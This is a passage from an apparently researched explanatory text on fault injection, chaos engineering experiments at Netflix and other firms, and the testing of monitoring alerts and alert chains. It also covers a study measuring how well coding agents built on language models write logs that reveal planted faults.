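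Such a filter suits an experiment on a system in service, where the bugs that matter are the ones that got past testing, but it would be wrong for an experiment on the tests themselves. If someone discards every fault that the tests catch and then measures how many of the remaining faults the tests catch, the result will be close to zero however good the tests are. An experimenter has to decide which real faults the planted ones should resemble, because the bugs that programmers write are a different population from the bugs that users meet.

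### Faults taken from production or written by language models

Another way to get realistic faults is to watch a system in operation and repeat what goes wrong. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool called Phoebe that does this. A program makes a system call when it needs something from the operating system, such as access to a file, and gets back an error code if the call fails. Linux has more than 300 system calls and over 100 error codes, so there are too many combinations to try, and some never occur. Phoebe records the combinations that do occur and injects those.

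One of their experiments used HedWig, an email server, handling a collection of 351 real emails. Over 24 hours, Phoebe recorded about 150 million uses of futex, a system call that parts of a program use to wait for one another. Only 126 of them failed with a code meaning "try again". When Phoebe injected this code into 5% of the calls, a third of the checks on the server's health found that it had crashed. Random injection missed this weakness. The server never crashed when the researchers injected randomly chosen codes into half of the same calls, for a total of 886 errors.

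Random codes could also have led developers to spend days on a problem that might never arise. When the researchers injected them into the call that accepts new connections, the server stayed broken after the injection stopped, but it recovered when they injected the code that occurs naturally.

Phoebe's errors are realistic in kind but not in frequency. During the 24 hours, the "try again" error typically affected no more than about 0.007% of futex calls in any 15-second interval, so the injected rate of 5% is about 700 times as high. Zhang and colleagues raise the rate because a rare error would take too long to observe, and because they want to know whether there is a rate the program can't withstand. The crashes show that there is such a rate for HedWig, but not that it would crash at the natural rate, at which it had just run for a day without crashing. The comparison with random injection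 is also rougher than it looks, because the two methods used different rates as well as different error codes, and injected only six and two errors in the experiment on new connections.

Language models are a third source of planted faults. Meta's ACH tool based its mutants on earlier privacy bugs to try to make them realistic in kind. It also discarded mutants that the existing tests caught, which had much the same effect as the filter Natella and colleagues proposed. Meta's later system, which plants mistakes a programmer might make in a particular change, provides more direct evidence of realism. In the eight cases where its tests exposed a confirmed bug, the predicted mistake was close enough to the real one for the same test to catch both.

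### Faults of a kind nobody has seen

All these attempts at realism draw on faults that somebody has already found. Developers had found and fixed all 357 Java bugs, and a test could reproduce each one. The researchers discarded bugs that they couldn't reproduce this way, which would tend to exclude those that appear only occasionally, when two events coincide. Phoebe can inject only errors that occurred while it was monitoring. A language model draws on more material, but it too was trained on what people had written down.

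A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, can give some idea of how much is missing. If faults keep coming from the same source, the probability that the next one will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past faults that are the only one of their kind. For example, if 20 out of 200 past faults are one-offs, the next fault has about a one in ten chance of being of a new kind.

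The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of bug. Just and colleagues sorted their 95 bugs without a matching mutant into 14 groups, and only one group, wrong type conversions, had a single member. By Good's method, about 1% of further bugs without a matching mutant would fall outside the 14 groups. But the largest group, the 37 wrong algorithms, is very loose. If each wrong algorithm counts as its own kind, 38 of the 95 bugs are one-offs, and the estimate rises to 40%.

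Good's method also assumes that future faults will come from the same source as past ones. When a company replaces its database or moves to a new type of processor, it can have thousands of old faults on file and still have none from the new system.

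## Chaos engineering: experiments on systems in use

Large online services change so fast that lists of past faults and test copies of the system soon go out of date. *Chaos Engineering* (2016), by Ali Basiri and colleagues at Netflix, reports that the company's engineers release code and change settings hundreds of times a day, and that nobody could reproduce the whole system in a laboratory. Chaos engineers therefore plant faults in the live service while customers are using it.

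In a book for O'Reilly, several of the same engineers describe problems with a laboratory copy besides its size. A test database doesn't behave like one full of real customers' data, and simulated users don't do the odd things real users do. The service also depends on other companies' systems. On Christmas Eve 2012, a problem with Amazon's load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused a significant Netflix outage.

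Some failures also come from interactions between parts that each work as designed and would pass their own tests. The O'Reilly book gives an imaginary example. A server that receives too many requests starts sending stored copies of earlier answers. This takes so little work that its processor is nearly idle, so the program that adjusts the number of servers shuts some down as surplus. The remaining servers then get more requests and start sending stored copies too. Users who get stale pages reload them, which adds more requests, until the whole service collapses.

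Some discoveries of this kind don't need a live system. In 2012 the online marketplace Etsy cut its new payment system off from an outside fraud-checking service. Payments went ahead without the check, as intended, but only after 60 seconds, because nobody had set a time limit and the default applied. A laboratory test might have found this too, if somebody had thought of cutting the connection.

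### Steady state, hypothesis, blast radius and abort condition

The steady state is a measurable sign that the service is working normally. Netflix uses stream starts per second, which counts the videos that viewers successfully start. An online shop might use completed purchases per second. Stream starts rise and fall in a regular daily pattern, so Netflix's engineers plot last week's figures on the same graph as today's to see whether today's look right. They prefer this measure to ones such as processor load, which can jump without any viewer noticing.

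The hypothesis is a prediction about the steady state. At Netflix, the prediction is usually that the planted fault will not change the steady state. For example, if the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching fails, people should still be able to start videos, though they may have to start from the beginning.

The blast radius is the share of users or machines that the experiment can harm. The abort condition is the result that makes the experimenters stop at once, such as 5% or more of requests failing. The O'Reilly book recommends setting the abort condition in advance, so that nobody has to decide how much harm is too much while the harm is happening.

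### From game days to chaos engineering

Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, designed Amazon's game days in the early 2000s, as the company's outages grew along with its sites. He told staff months ahead that a data centre would go down, but not which one or exactly when. Then his team switched it off. In one exercise he wrote a minute-by-minute script for a fire and had people pose as building staff and phone the operations team with updates.

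Google began similar exercises a few years later. They ran around the clock for three or four days and occupied hundreds of engineers. Some tests were technical, such as powering down a data centre or corrupting data. Others removed people, for instance by making a whole team unreachable for 72 hours, as an earthquake might. When Google took down a network in São Paulo, its links in Mexico also broke because of a dependency nobody had known about.

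Netflix made faults routine with Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random during working hours, so engineers have to build services that can lose a server on any weekday. *Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) dates the program to 2010 and Netflix's public account of it to 2011. Netflix later added both a tool that makes calls between services fail and Chaos Kong, a monthly exercise that simulates the loss of an entire Amazon region.

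In 2015 the Netflix team posted four principles online, which they explained in the 2016 paper. The principles were to build a hypothesis around the steady state, vary real-world events, run experiments in production, and automate them to run continuously. The O'Reilly book lists a fifth, to minimise the blast radius.

It is unclear how much of this came from fault-tolerant computing. The Netflix team concedes in the 2016 paper that its concepts are "not fundamentally new", and opens the paper with Jim Gray, a computer scientist who wrote about fault tolerance in the 1980s. But the team quotes Gray's advice, which was to install proven hardware and software and then leave it alone, to explain why an internet company can't follow it. The team names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook as companies doing similar work. Netflix's later papers on its experiment platform cite none of the hardware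 injection campaigns of the 1980s and 1990s.

The models the founders named came from elsewhere. Robbins adapted fire drills, and the O'Reilly book compares chaos experiments to clinical trials. Netflix based its platform's experimental design on "canary" releases, in which a company tries new code on a few servers before using it everywhere. The missing citations are weak evidence that the founders worked independently, since engineers don't cite everything they learn from, and the spare servers and fallbacks the founders were testing are old ideas in fault tolerance. The founders probably inherited these protective mechanisms and largely reinvented the experiments.

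Chaos engineering reinvented fault injection with the same four parts that Arlat listed for injection experiments: faults, activity, readouts and measures. The main difference is that chaos engineers use real traffic as the activity, whereas the Delta-4 team had to invent network traffic to run while their faults were present.

### How Netflix's platform runs an experiment

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak et al., 2017) describes an early version of the platform, in which an engineer might divert 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes and judge the result by watching a dashboard. Two years later, the platform had automated most of this work. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein et al., 2019) explains the later version through an experiment on the bookmark service, which records where viewers stopped watching.

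1. Set-up. An engineer asks the platform to fail all calls to the bookmark service from a service called API. If API runs on 180 servers, the platform starts two extra groups of two servers each, with the same software and settings.
2. Assignment. The platform picks 1% of active users at random for the experimental group and another 1% for the control group.
3. Tagging. The program that receives all incoming requests attaches a label to those from the chosen users, which directs them to their group's servers. For the experimental group, the label also carries an instruction to fail calls to the bookmark service. It travels with the request from service to service. When a server is about to call the bookmark service, a shared piece of code reads the label and returns an error instead.
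4. Comparison. The platform counts successful and failed stream starts in both groups. It also compares the servers' response times, error rates and processor loads.
5. Stopping. If the experimental group seems to be suffering badly, the platform ends the experiment early.
6. Analysis. The platform removes the extra servers, and a statistical program checks whether the differences between the groups are larger than chance would explain.

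The control group needs new servers too. Otherwise a difference between the groups might come from moving users to a small, newly started set of servers rather than from the fault.

Concentrating the users on two servers also makes a small experiment resemble a large failure. Every call from those two servers to the bookmark service fails, as it would on all 180 servers in a real outage. If the same 1% of users were spread over all 180, calls would fail only occasionally on each server, which might handle the failures easily.

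Stopping an experiment early requires fresh data, but the newest figures in Netflix's main monitoring system are typically five minutes old. The team therefore built a separate count of stream starts that updates every second and lags by only a few seconds. To limit the damage further, experiments run only on weekdays between nine and five. All experiments together may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region.

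At first, engineers at Netflix had to set up their own experiments, and only a few teams did so regularly. The platform's developers then wrote a program called Monocle to generate experiments automatically. For each call from one service to another, Monocle can generate experiments with three faults: an outright failure, a delay just short of the time limit, and a delay just beyond it.

Monocle ranks the possible experiments by a score. The score starts at 100 for a call wrapped in protective code that can supply a fallback answer, and at 1 for a bare call. Monocle multiplies this by up to 1,000 depending on the share of requests that use the call, by one plus the number of retries, and by the number of connections between the protective code and the calls it wraps. Protective code that 20% of requests use, with one retry and one wrapped call, scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1, or 200,000. Monocle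 then multiplies the score by 3 for a failure experiment, 2 for a short delay and 1 for a long delay.

An experiment that looks unsafe, perhaps because the call has no fallback, gets a negative score. A call used by fewer than 0.1% of requests scores zero. Monocle runs only experiments with positive scores, so it tests common calls whose failure Netflix already expects to survive. This protects viewers, but the share of experiments passed can't be used to estimate how often Netflix would survive faults in general.

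### What the experiments found and missed

Basiri and colleagues report that the automatic experiments exposed "several cases" of wrongly set time limits and of services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. They don't give the number of experiments or the share that found a problem.

One experiment exposed a time limit that was far longer than the call normally needed. A server typically has ten threads for a given kind of call, and each thread can wait for one answer at a time. If an answer takes a tenth of a second, ten threads can handle 100 calls a second. The experiment added about 0.9 seconds to each call, which in this example would cut the capacity to 10 a second. All the threads became busy, and the server rejected further calls and then gave only fallback answers for a while. The remedy was to shorten the time limit so that threads would be freed sooner.

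Some apparent findings were false. One device that keeps failing and retrying can produce a large share of a small group's errors. Suppose each group normally records 20 errors an hour, and a faulty television that retries every ten seconds is assigned to the experimental group. It adds 360 errors an hour, so the planted fault appears to have done serious harm. The counts were so noisy that Netflix had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment. Other teams would have lost confidence in a tool that often raised false alarms, so someone on the platform team also had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious.

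A passed experiment could be misleading too. If one brand of television accounts for 0.2% of viewing and the planted fault stops all streaming on it, total stream starts fall by only 0.2%, which the analysis will probably miss. Adding more users of that brand to the experiment would help, but Netflix was reluctant to put more of them at risk.

The platform was also limited to planting certain kinds of fault. In one experiment it made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. But in an incident at Netflix, the directory that services use to find one another listed none of that service's servers, a failure the experiment hadn't imitated.

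### Harm to users

The obvious objection to chaos engineering is that it causes customers avoidable harm. The O'Reilly book cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of a backup power source for the coolant pumps. It also acknowledges that some of Netflix's experiments affected more users than planned and needed an emergency stop.

They reply that failures will happen anyway, and that a small failure that engineers are watching is better than a large one that surprises them. The arithmetic supports this when the fault stays within the planned blast radius. An experiment that stops 1% of viewers from watching for half an hour loses as much viewing time as an 18-second outage for everyone. Most experiments should do far less harm, because engineers aren't supposed to plant a fault that they expect to cause serious trouble. If they already know about a weakness, they should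 fix it before experimenting.

The book recommends starting with a few test devices, then a small share of real users, then the whole service. Each stage makes the next less risky, but some faults do harm only at scale. A service may keep working when a few requests time out but collapse when many do, so it can still fail at full scale after passing every smaller experiment.

Abort rules can also fail, because each relies on a detector. If the count of stream starts is wrong, the experiment may continue while it harms viewers. Raising the threshold to avoid false stops also makes the rule more likely to miss a real problem. A careful team would test the abort rule before relying on it.

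The comparison with clinical trials is limited because patients in a trial agree to take part, while Netflix's viewers generally don't know they are in an experiment. The lack of consent matters little if the worst outcome is a film that won't start. But the book itself rules out feeding false sensor readings to self-driving cars with unsuspecting passengers inside.

### Evidence of benefit

The sources agree that planted faults expose real weaknesses. It is much less certain whether companies that plant faults later have fewer or shorter outages.

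In their 2024 review, Owotogbe and colleagues describe chaos engineering as widely used in finance, healthcare and large technology companies. To explain why it matters, they cite losses such as an estimated $160 million from Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021. But the benefit of chaos engineering depends on how many outages it prevents, which such figures don't measure. In their later GitHub study, the researchers describe the review's evidence as qualitative only.

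The GitHub study measures use more directly. The researchers searched public software projects for ten popular chaos engineering tools, using data updated in August 2026. They found 5,410 possible uses and kept 1,275 after checking them by hand. Three tools accounted for 69% of these, and about half of the projects had no more than 50 recorded changes. Personal projects were almost as common as industrial ones (33% against 35%). The files show that somebody set up a tool, but not whether the experiment ever ran or what it achieved.

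Network faults made up 45% of the faults in these projects, and shutting down servers or other running instances made up another 30%. Faults inside the application itself made up under 3%. The O'Reilly book says that hardware malfunction is not a common cause of downtime, and Basiri and colleagues say that failures at Netflix more often come from changes its own engineers make. The most popular planted faults may therefore be unlike the most common real ones. They are still useful for testing whether a service copes when a call to another service fails, because many causes look the same from outside. If the calling service gets only an error, it makes little difference whether the other service has crashed, is overloaded or contains a new bug. Planted faults are less useful for testing an alert that should recognise the cause.

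*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles and blog posts by practitioners to see which principles they considered important. Running experiments in production, Netflix's most distinctive principle, was one of the least popular. Only 16 of the 50 sources treated it as a main concept, while 35 discussed containing the impact of experiments. Several recommended experimenting in a test environment rather than in production. The review is evidence of what practitioners recommend, and 32 of the 50 sources came from companies that sell tools.

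Most of the remaining evidence that chaos engineering helps comes from companies describing their own programmes. Netflix's engineers, for example, wrote "The Business Case for Chaos Engineering", which Cameron presents for the IEEE Computer Society. The 2016 paper calls Chaos Monkey a success because Netflix's engineers now routinely design for server failures. This benefit is plausible, but the paper gives no outage rates from before and after. Google's organisers said they could quite easily get 80% to 85% of the problems from each exercise fixed, and that faults which had caused serious trouble two or three years earlier no longer did. This is better evidence because they repeated the same tests, but it doesn't show how many outages the repairs prevented.

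A company could test whether chaos experiments reduce outages by running them on a randomly chosen half of its services and comparing outages in the two halves over several years. None of these sources reports such a trial, although Netflix's platform assigns users at random to make its comparisons fair.

### Making an alert part of the hypothesis

The usual hypothesis is that users will notice nothing, so a passed experiment is evidence that the system tolerates the fault, but it may not be evidence about detection. At Netflix, an alert pages the engineers on duty when stream starts drop. The hypothesis is that stream starts won't drop, so the alert shouldn't fire if the hypothesis is correct.

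Individual teams at Netflix also set alerts on internal measures such as response times, and some of these may fire during an experiment. But if a particular alert fails to fire, people are unlikely to notice unless someone has written down that it should.

Suppose a company has an alert that should fire when more than 5% of calls to its bookmark service have failed over the past ten minutes. There are two hypotheses it could test:

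- Tolerance: if calls to the bookmark service fail, viewers in the experimental group will start as many videos as those in the control group.
- Detection: if 10% of calls to the bookmark service fail on the experimental servers, the bookmark alert will fire there within 12 minutes, and the same rule will stay silent on the control servers.

The time limit is based on the alert rule. If traffic is steady and no other calls fail, failing 10% of calls brings the ten-minute average to 5% after five minutes. If the monitoring data also lag by five minutes, the alert can't fire until about ten minutes after the fault begins, so twelve minutes leaves a small margin. If an abort rule ends the experiment after four minutes, the average never rises above 4%, so the alert shouldn't fire and the run doesn't count as a miss.

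The control servers add a check for false alarms, which most injection experiments lack. If the rule fires on a control server, where nobody planted a fault, either the alarm is false or something else has gone wrong.

One experiment can test both hypotheses, with four possible results:

| Viewers | Bookmark alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Fires in time | The system tolerates the fault and the alert detects it |
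| Unaffected | Silent | The system tolerates the fault, but the alert misses it |
| Affected | Fires in time | The alert detects a fault that the system doesn't tolerate |
| Affected | Silent | The system neither tolerates nor detects the fault |

An ordinary chaos experiment would count both of the first two results as successes, but the second means that a real bookmark failure could last for days before anyone at the company found out.

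A small blast radius makes detection harder to test. If all bookmark calls fail for 1% of users, the failure rate across the whole service rises to only about 1%, so an alert set at 5% should not fire. The detection hypothesis therefore applies the alert rule to the experimental servers alone. This tests the counters and the calculation, but it requires a copy of the rule, and the original might still contain a mistake that the copy doesn't.

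To test the original alert, the company would have to make more than 5% of all bookmark calls fail, exceeding Netflix's limit on experimental traffic. It might accept that for bookmarks, because viewers would lose only their place in a film. Testing an alert on stream starts is harder to justify, since the direct method is to stop a noticeable number of people from watching.

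## Testing the whole path from fault to human response

An alert can fire correctly on a company's servers and still do no good, because a person has to hear about it and act. The alert chain is the sequence from a fault to that person's response. It has five links:

1. Collection. A monitoring agent, a small program on each server, measures something such as failed calls and sends the figures to a central system.
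2. Evaluation. The central system applies its alert rules to the figures.
3. Notification. A routing program looks up who is on call, meaning responsible for problems at that hour, and contacts them.
4. Acknowledgement. The person confirms that they have seen the alert.
5. Response. The person fixes the fault or limits the damage.

An alert has to get through every link, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five links works 95% of the time, given that the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. A team could test the links one by one, find that each works 95% of the time, and still miss nearly a quarter of its outages.

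### How each link breaks

Tammy Butow, an engineer at the chaos engineering company Gremlin, collected cases of broken alert chains in *Tests from the crypt* (Increment, 2019). She tells them as ghost stories and names no companies, so they show how a chain can break but not how often.

Two of her cases concern collection. In one, a team rushed out a feature for several large customers without installing any monitoring. Customers complained every day that the feature hung or deleted their data, and the reliability engineers who came to help realised within five minutes that nobody could see how it was running. In the other, monitoring agents that had been working stopped reporting. The engineer on call found out because she was looking at the dashboards and noticed they had been empty for five minutes.

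The rule failed in a different case. An alert woke an engineer at three in the morning and cleared itself before he could do anything. He decided it was too sensitive, changed it to fire after 15 minutes of trouble instead of five, and forgot to tell his colleagues. A week later he slept through a 15-minute outage. The company was aiming for 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so the outage used up nearly three years' allowance.

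Notification can fail even if the alerting rule is right. HelpMeTest's *Testing Prometheus Alerting Rules*, a software vendor's blog post, warns of mismatched labels in the routing settings. For example, if alerts are labelled with the receiving team's name and a reorganisation changes that name, the alerts may go to a default mailbox that nobody reads.

Butow describes a failed acknowledgement in which an engineer acknowledged every alert from bed and went back to sleep. His manager became suspicious because the alerts kept firing after he had quickly acknowledged them.

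Even a conscientious engineer may not know how to respond to an alert. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, surveyed 18 on-call engineers at Huawei Cloud, where each alert comes with written instructions. Four called the instructions helpful. The other 14, including all ten engineers with more than three years' experience, said the help was limited.

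### Four tests and the links they reach

The easiest test checks a rule without a running service. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, includes a program for this. Its *Unit testing for rules* explains that the tester writes a file containing made-up series of measurements and the alerts that should be firing at a given moment. In its example, one series shows a server that is up for seven minutes and then down for eight.

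A tester could check the bookmark alert, with its 5% threshold and ten-minute average, by entering 100 calls a minute, with no failures for ten minutes and then ten failures a minute. The alert should be silent five minutes into the fault, when the average is exactly 5%, and should fire a minute later, when it reaches 6%. If someone later raises the threshold to 7% or doubles the averaging period, the second check fails. A test like this might have helped the engineer who made his alert less sensitive at three in the morning, because he would have had to change the test too, and a colleague reviewing the change might have objected.

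Many engineers check a new rule less formally, by running it on data from a past incident. Packt's *Unit-testing alerting rules*, part of a technical book, calls this valid but notes that it doesn't protect the rule when somebody changes it later. Copying the incident's figures into a rule test would provide that protection.

A rule test can't detect a problem with data collection because it supplies its own data. Suppose a developer renames the counter of failed calls. The rule and its test file both still use the old name, so the test passes. In the live system, the rule receives no data and never fires.

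A heartbeat tests whether the monitoring system is still running and can send messages. Engineers write a rule that is always true, such as "1 equals 1", so the system sends a notification every few minutes. The notifications go to a separate service, which raises the alarm if they stop. If the monitoring system crashes or loses its network connection, somebody learns of it within minutes. The separate service should run in a different location, so that one power cut does not stop both.

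A heartbeat can't show that any other rule is right, because its own rule uses no measurements. Suppose a programmer types 5 instead of 0.05 in the bookmark rule. The share of failed calls can't exceed 1, so the bookmark alert will never fire, but the heartbeat will continue, as it would even if someone deleted every other rule. The heartbeat also tests only part of the route to a person. It goes to the outside service, while the bookmark alert goes to an engineer's phone, so a wrong phone number affects only the bookmark alert.

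Engineers can apply the same principle to individual services. Huawei's monitoring system sends each service regular requests and raises an alert if the service doesn't answer for a set time. But a system like this checks only the services registered with it, so it won't raise an alert if an unregistered service fails. Butow suggests creating a service without a monitoring agent to see whether that triggers an alert.

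To test the rest of the route, engineers can send a harmless signal along it. For antivirus software, the standard signal is the EICAR test file, a 68-character string that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. An engineer can check a company's mail filter by emailing the file to a colleague. If the filter blocks it and the security team receives a warning, the scanner is examining incoming mail and its warnings reach the right people. The test doesn't show that the scanner recognises real viruses, because its makers programmed it to recognise this exact string.

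An engineer can test the bookmark alert's route by putting a fake one into the routing program and seeing whose phone rings. The message can say it is a test, but it has to carry the same labels as a real alert, or it may take a different route. This checks notification and shows how quickly the person acknowledges the alert. It skips collection and evaluation, and it can't test the response because there is nothing to fix.

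Only a full drill begins with a fault. The team makes 10% of bookmark calls fail and records when each step happens. Suppose the monitoring data lag by five minutes, the alert fires 11 minutes after the fault begins, and the engineer acknowledges it at 14 minutes and restores the service at 40. A faster alert rule could save a few minutes at most, but better instructions might save much of the 26 minutes she spent working out what to do.

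| What breaks | Rule test | Heartbeat | Test signal | Full drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new service has no monitoring agent | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Somebody mistypes the threshold | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The monitoring system crashes | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| The alert goes to the wrong team | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
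| The engineer acknowledges the alert and goes back to sleep | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The last column overstates what drills find, because a drill finds these problems only for the service, fault and person involved, and only on the day it runs. For example, if a threshold is mistyped as 7% and the planted fault makes 10% of calls fail, the alert still fires, only later. Teams also run few drills. Butow recommends monthly exercises of two to four hours. A team that passes 12 in a row can be 95% confident only that its chain fails less than about 22% of the time, even if the chain doesn't change during the year.

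A drill can also exercise one part of the chain and leave another untested. When the agents stopped reporting in Butow's case, the team had recently practised for exactly this problem. Once the engineer reported the gap, the right people were in touch almost immediately. But the failed agents hadn't triggered an alert, as they should have.

### Experiments on whether the data reveal a fault

Even a perfect rule can't detect a fault that makes no difference to the measurements. *Informed and Assessable Observability Design Decisions in Cloud-native Microservice Applications* (Borges, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) presents OXN, a tool for finding out when this happens. Like a chaos engineering tool, OXN plants faults in a running system, but it can also change what the system measures and how often.

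The researchers tested a demonstration online shop of 20 services, with 50 simulated users. They planted three faults in the service that recommends products: they froze it, made it lose 15% of its network packets, or delayed its network traffic by up to 90 milliseconds. Each run lasted ten minutes, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

They looked for the faults in three measurements: the shop's total processor use, a recommendation count reported once a minute, and the duration of traces, each of which records one request's path through the services. The shop kept traces for only 1% of requests.

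The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier as the detector, to distinguish data recorded during a fault from data recorded in normal operation. They called a fault visible in a measurement if the classifier was right more than 70% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Measurement | Service frozen | 15% packet loss | Delay up to 90 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use | 83% | 86% | 50% |
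| Trace duration, 1% of requests | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| Recommendations, reported once a minute | 89% | 42% | 43% |
| Recommendations, reported more often | not repeated | 72% | 59% |
| Trace duration, 5% of requests | not repeated | 58% | 77% |
| Trace duration, 10% of requests | not repeated | 60% | 70% |

With the original settings, the delay was invisible in all three measurements. Keeping traces for 5% of requests made it visible and increased processor time by about 3%. Keeping 10% increased processor time by over 5% and did not improve detection. Processor time may understate the resources used to collect more data. In *Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices* (2025), Legler, Werner and colleagues later extended the tool to measure energy. They found that ignoring networks and storage can understate the energy use of supporting services, such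 as monitoring, by up to 63%.

The experiment shows that a setting most teams probably never think about can determine whether a fault is detectable. The exact percentages are less reliable. Some are well below 50%, which suggests a good deal of noise, and 10% of traces oddly revealed less than 5% of traces did.

A useful alert also requires much more than a visible fault. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the same faults, which a company would seldom have. Its accuracy of 77% is too low for paging anyone. If it were wrong 23% of the time both during faults and in normal operation, and a fault were present 1% of the time, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Borges and colleagues left alerting systems and the time to detection for future work, so their results mainly concern the first step from fault to human response.

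The data also depend on what programmers choose to record, which they increasingly leave to AI coding tools. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?*, asked coding agents based on three language models to build online systems from 200 written specifications. The researchers then ran the systems under simulated use and planted up to 13 kinds of fault, including stopped databases, slow networks, overloaded processors and wrong clocks.

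They searched each system's logs, the messages a program writes about its own activity, for explicit evidence of the planted fault. For example, if they had stopped the database, a message about a refused connection would count, but an ordinary record of a request would not.

| Model | Systems that ran | Faults with a signal, all systems | Faults with a signal, running systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
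| GPT-5.5 | 151 of 200 | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 154 of 200 | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 136 of 200 | 14.0% | 20.6% |

The middle column, Tao and colleagues' headline result, counts a system that never ran as having missed every fault planned for it. The last column is a better measure of the logs. Its values are still low, and the researchers found that the systems wrote plenty of log messages unrelated to the fault.

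Faults that cause explicit errors were the easiest to find. Across all three models, faults showed up in the logs in 27% of the cases where another service returned errors, 20% of those where a service was shut down, and just over 1% of those with a wrong clock. But the researchers counted every planned fault, whether or not it did any harm. In one example with a wrong clock, the system went on answering requests normally. Some systems may have coped with an overloaded processor or a wrong clock, in which case it is hard to count the lack of any sign in the logs as a miss.

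The study covered only logs, so an alert on failed requests or slow responses might have caught many of the same faults. It also didn't test planted faults in comparable systems written by people, so it can't show that coding agents do worse than human programmers.

In a related experiment that did involve human work, researchers removed the logging and other monitoring code from 1,223 pieces of existing software and asked the agents to put it back. The agents were better at choosing where to record something than what to record. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original, the best scores were 0.63 for position and 0.40 for content. When asked explicitly for better monitoring, the agents mostly added more of it. GPT-5.5 increased its monitoring statements from 2.1 to 4.9 per piece of code, while the share of its recorded terms that matched the original fell from 33% to 20%.

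The researchers also gave the agents written guidance based on about 200 changes that experienced engineers had made to help diagnose real failures. GPT-5.5's headline rate rose from 5.0% to 13.6%, but the other two models gained less than three percentage points each.

### What records of real alerts show

In these experiments, the researchers knew about every fault because they had planted it. Studies of companies' alert records cover real services on a huge scale, but nobody has a complete list of the faults.

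Yang and colleagues analysed more than four million alerts that 2,010 rules at Huawei Cloud produced over two years. They looked for problems among the rules whose alerts took longest to deal with, and in hours when a region had more than 200 alerts. They also read incident reports and asked experienced engineers to confirm each type of problem.

They identified six problems with alerts. Some alerts had vague names, such as "Instance x is abnormal". Others had the wrong severity, or relied on outdated rules about things that no longer affected customers. Some switched on and off repeatedly or cleared themselves almost at once. The same rule might produce alerts for hours, and one fault could set off alerts in every service that depended on the faulty one. In a typical case of the last problem, a storage service ran out of disk space, and two minutes later a database that relied on it began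 reporting that it could not save changes.

During one morning's "alert storm", 2,751 alerts arrived in five hours, or one every six and a half seconds. About 30% came from a single rule with the lowest severity. Such storms happened weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said they were very tiring. An important new alert is hard to find during a storm, and it may also arrive late because storms can slow the monitoring system.

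Huawei's engineers respond by blocking alerts that they consider uninformative. This makes the remaining alerts easier to notice, but engineers can miss a problem if an update makes a blocked alert meaningful again. Yang and colleagues say that engineers have to reconfigure these blocks after updates, and that deciding when to remove one is a serious problem.

The study is good evidence that useless alerts are common and that engineers find them a burden. It does not give a rate of missed faults, because a fault that sets off no alert does not appear in a table of alerts, and the incident reports include only faults that somebody eventually noticed.

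In *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (Srinivas, Husain and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft engineers describe 30,920 monitors in 791 of the company's services, an average of 39 per service. A monitor here combines something to measure with a rule for raising an alert. More than half of the services monitored the share of successful requests, spare capacity, availability and response time.

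The researchers report that service owners create monitors largely by trial and error, and often add one only after an incident shows it was missing. This produces gaps in some places and duplicates in others. The researchers therefore tried to recommend monitors based on what similar services had. Simple versions were hardly better than guessing for most types of resource. A more elaborate version did better, with users rating its usefulness at 4.27 out of 5.

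A high rating doesn't mean that the recommended monitors would catch more faults. The study also considered only resources that already had some measurement, so it couldn't identify a resource that everyone had overlooked. And because the study is an inventory, it counts a monitor whose threshold can never be reached the same as one that works. To tell them apart, Srinivas and colleagues would have had to plant faults or check the monitors against past incidents.

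### Testing again after every change

A passed test applies only to the version of the chain that the team tested. Suppose a company changes its rules, routes or measurements 20 times a month, and each change has a 1% chance of breaking something without anybody noticing. After a year, the chance of at least one hidden break is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%.

As a remedy, Butow recommends automating the tests from past exercises and running them regularly. In *Continuous Observability Assurance in Cloud-Native Applications*, Borges and Werner (2025) propose that after an outage, the engineer responsible for the follow-up write an OXN experiment that reproduces the fault, and that the team rerun it after later changes. They demonstrated this only with a simulated delay in the same demonstration shop, and acknowledge that it still needs to be tried with working engineers.

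Rule tests are easy to repeat, because a computer can run them whenever somebody edits a rule, without disturbing anyone. Tests that reach people are more expensive. If Huawei sent its engineers one test alert a month for each of its 2,010 rules, they would receive 67 a day. A person who gets that many test alerts has every reason to start acknowledging them without looking, which is the habit that made Butow's engineer useless. (How else people behave when they know about a drill is a separate problem.)

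Most of those test alerts would be unnecessary, because many rules share a route. If the 2,010 rules used 40 routes, testing each route once a month would take 40 alerts. The company could test the rules themselves by computer and save full drills for the faults that would do the most harm. It should also send an extra test alert whenever a route changes, for example when a new person joins the on-call rota.

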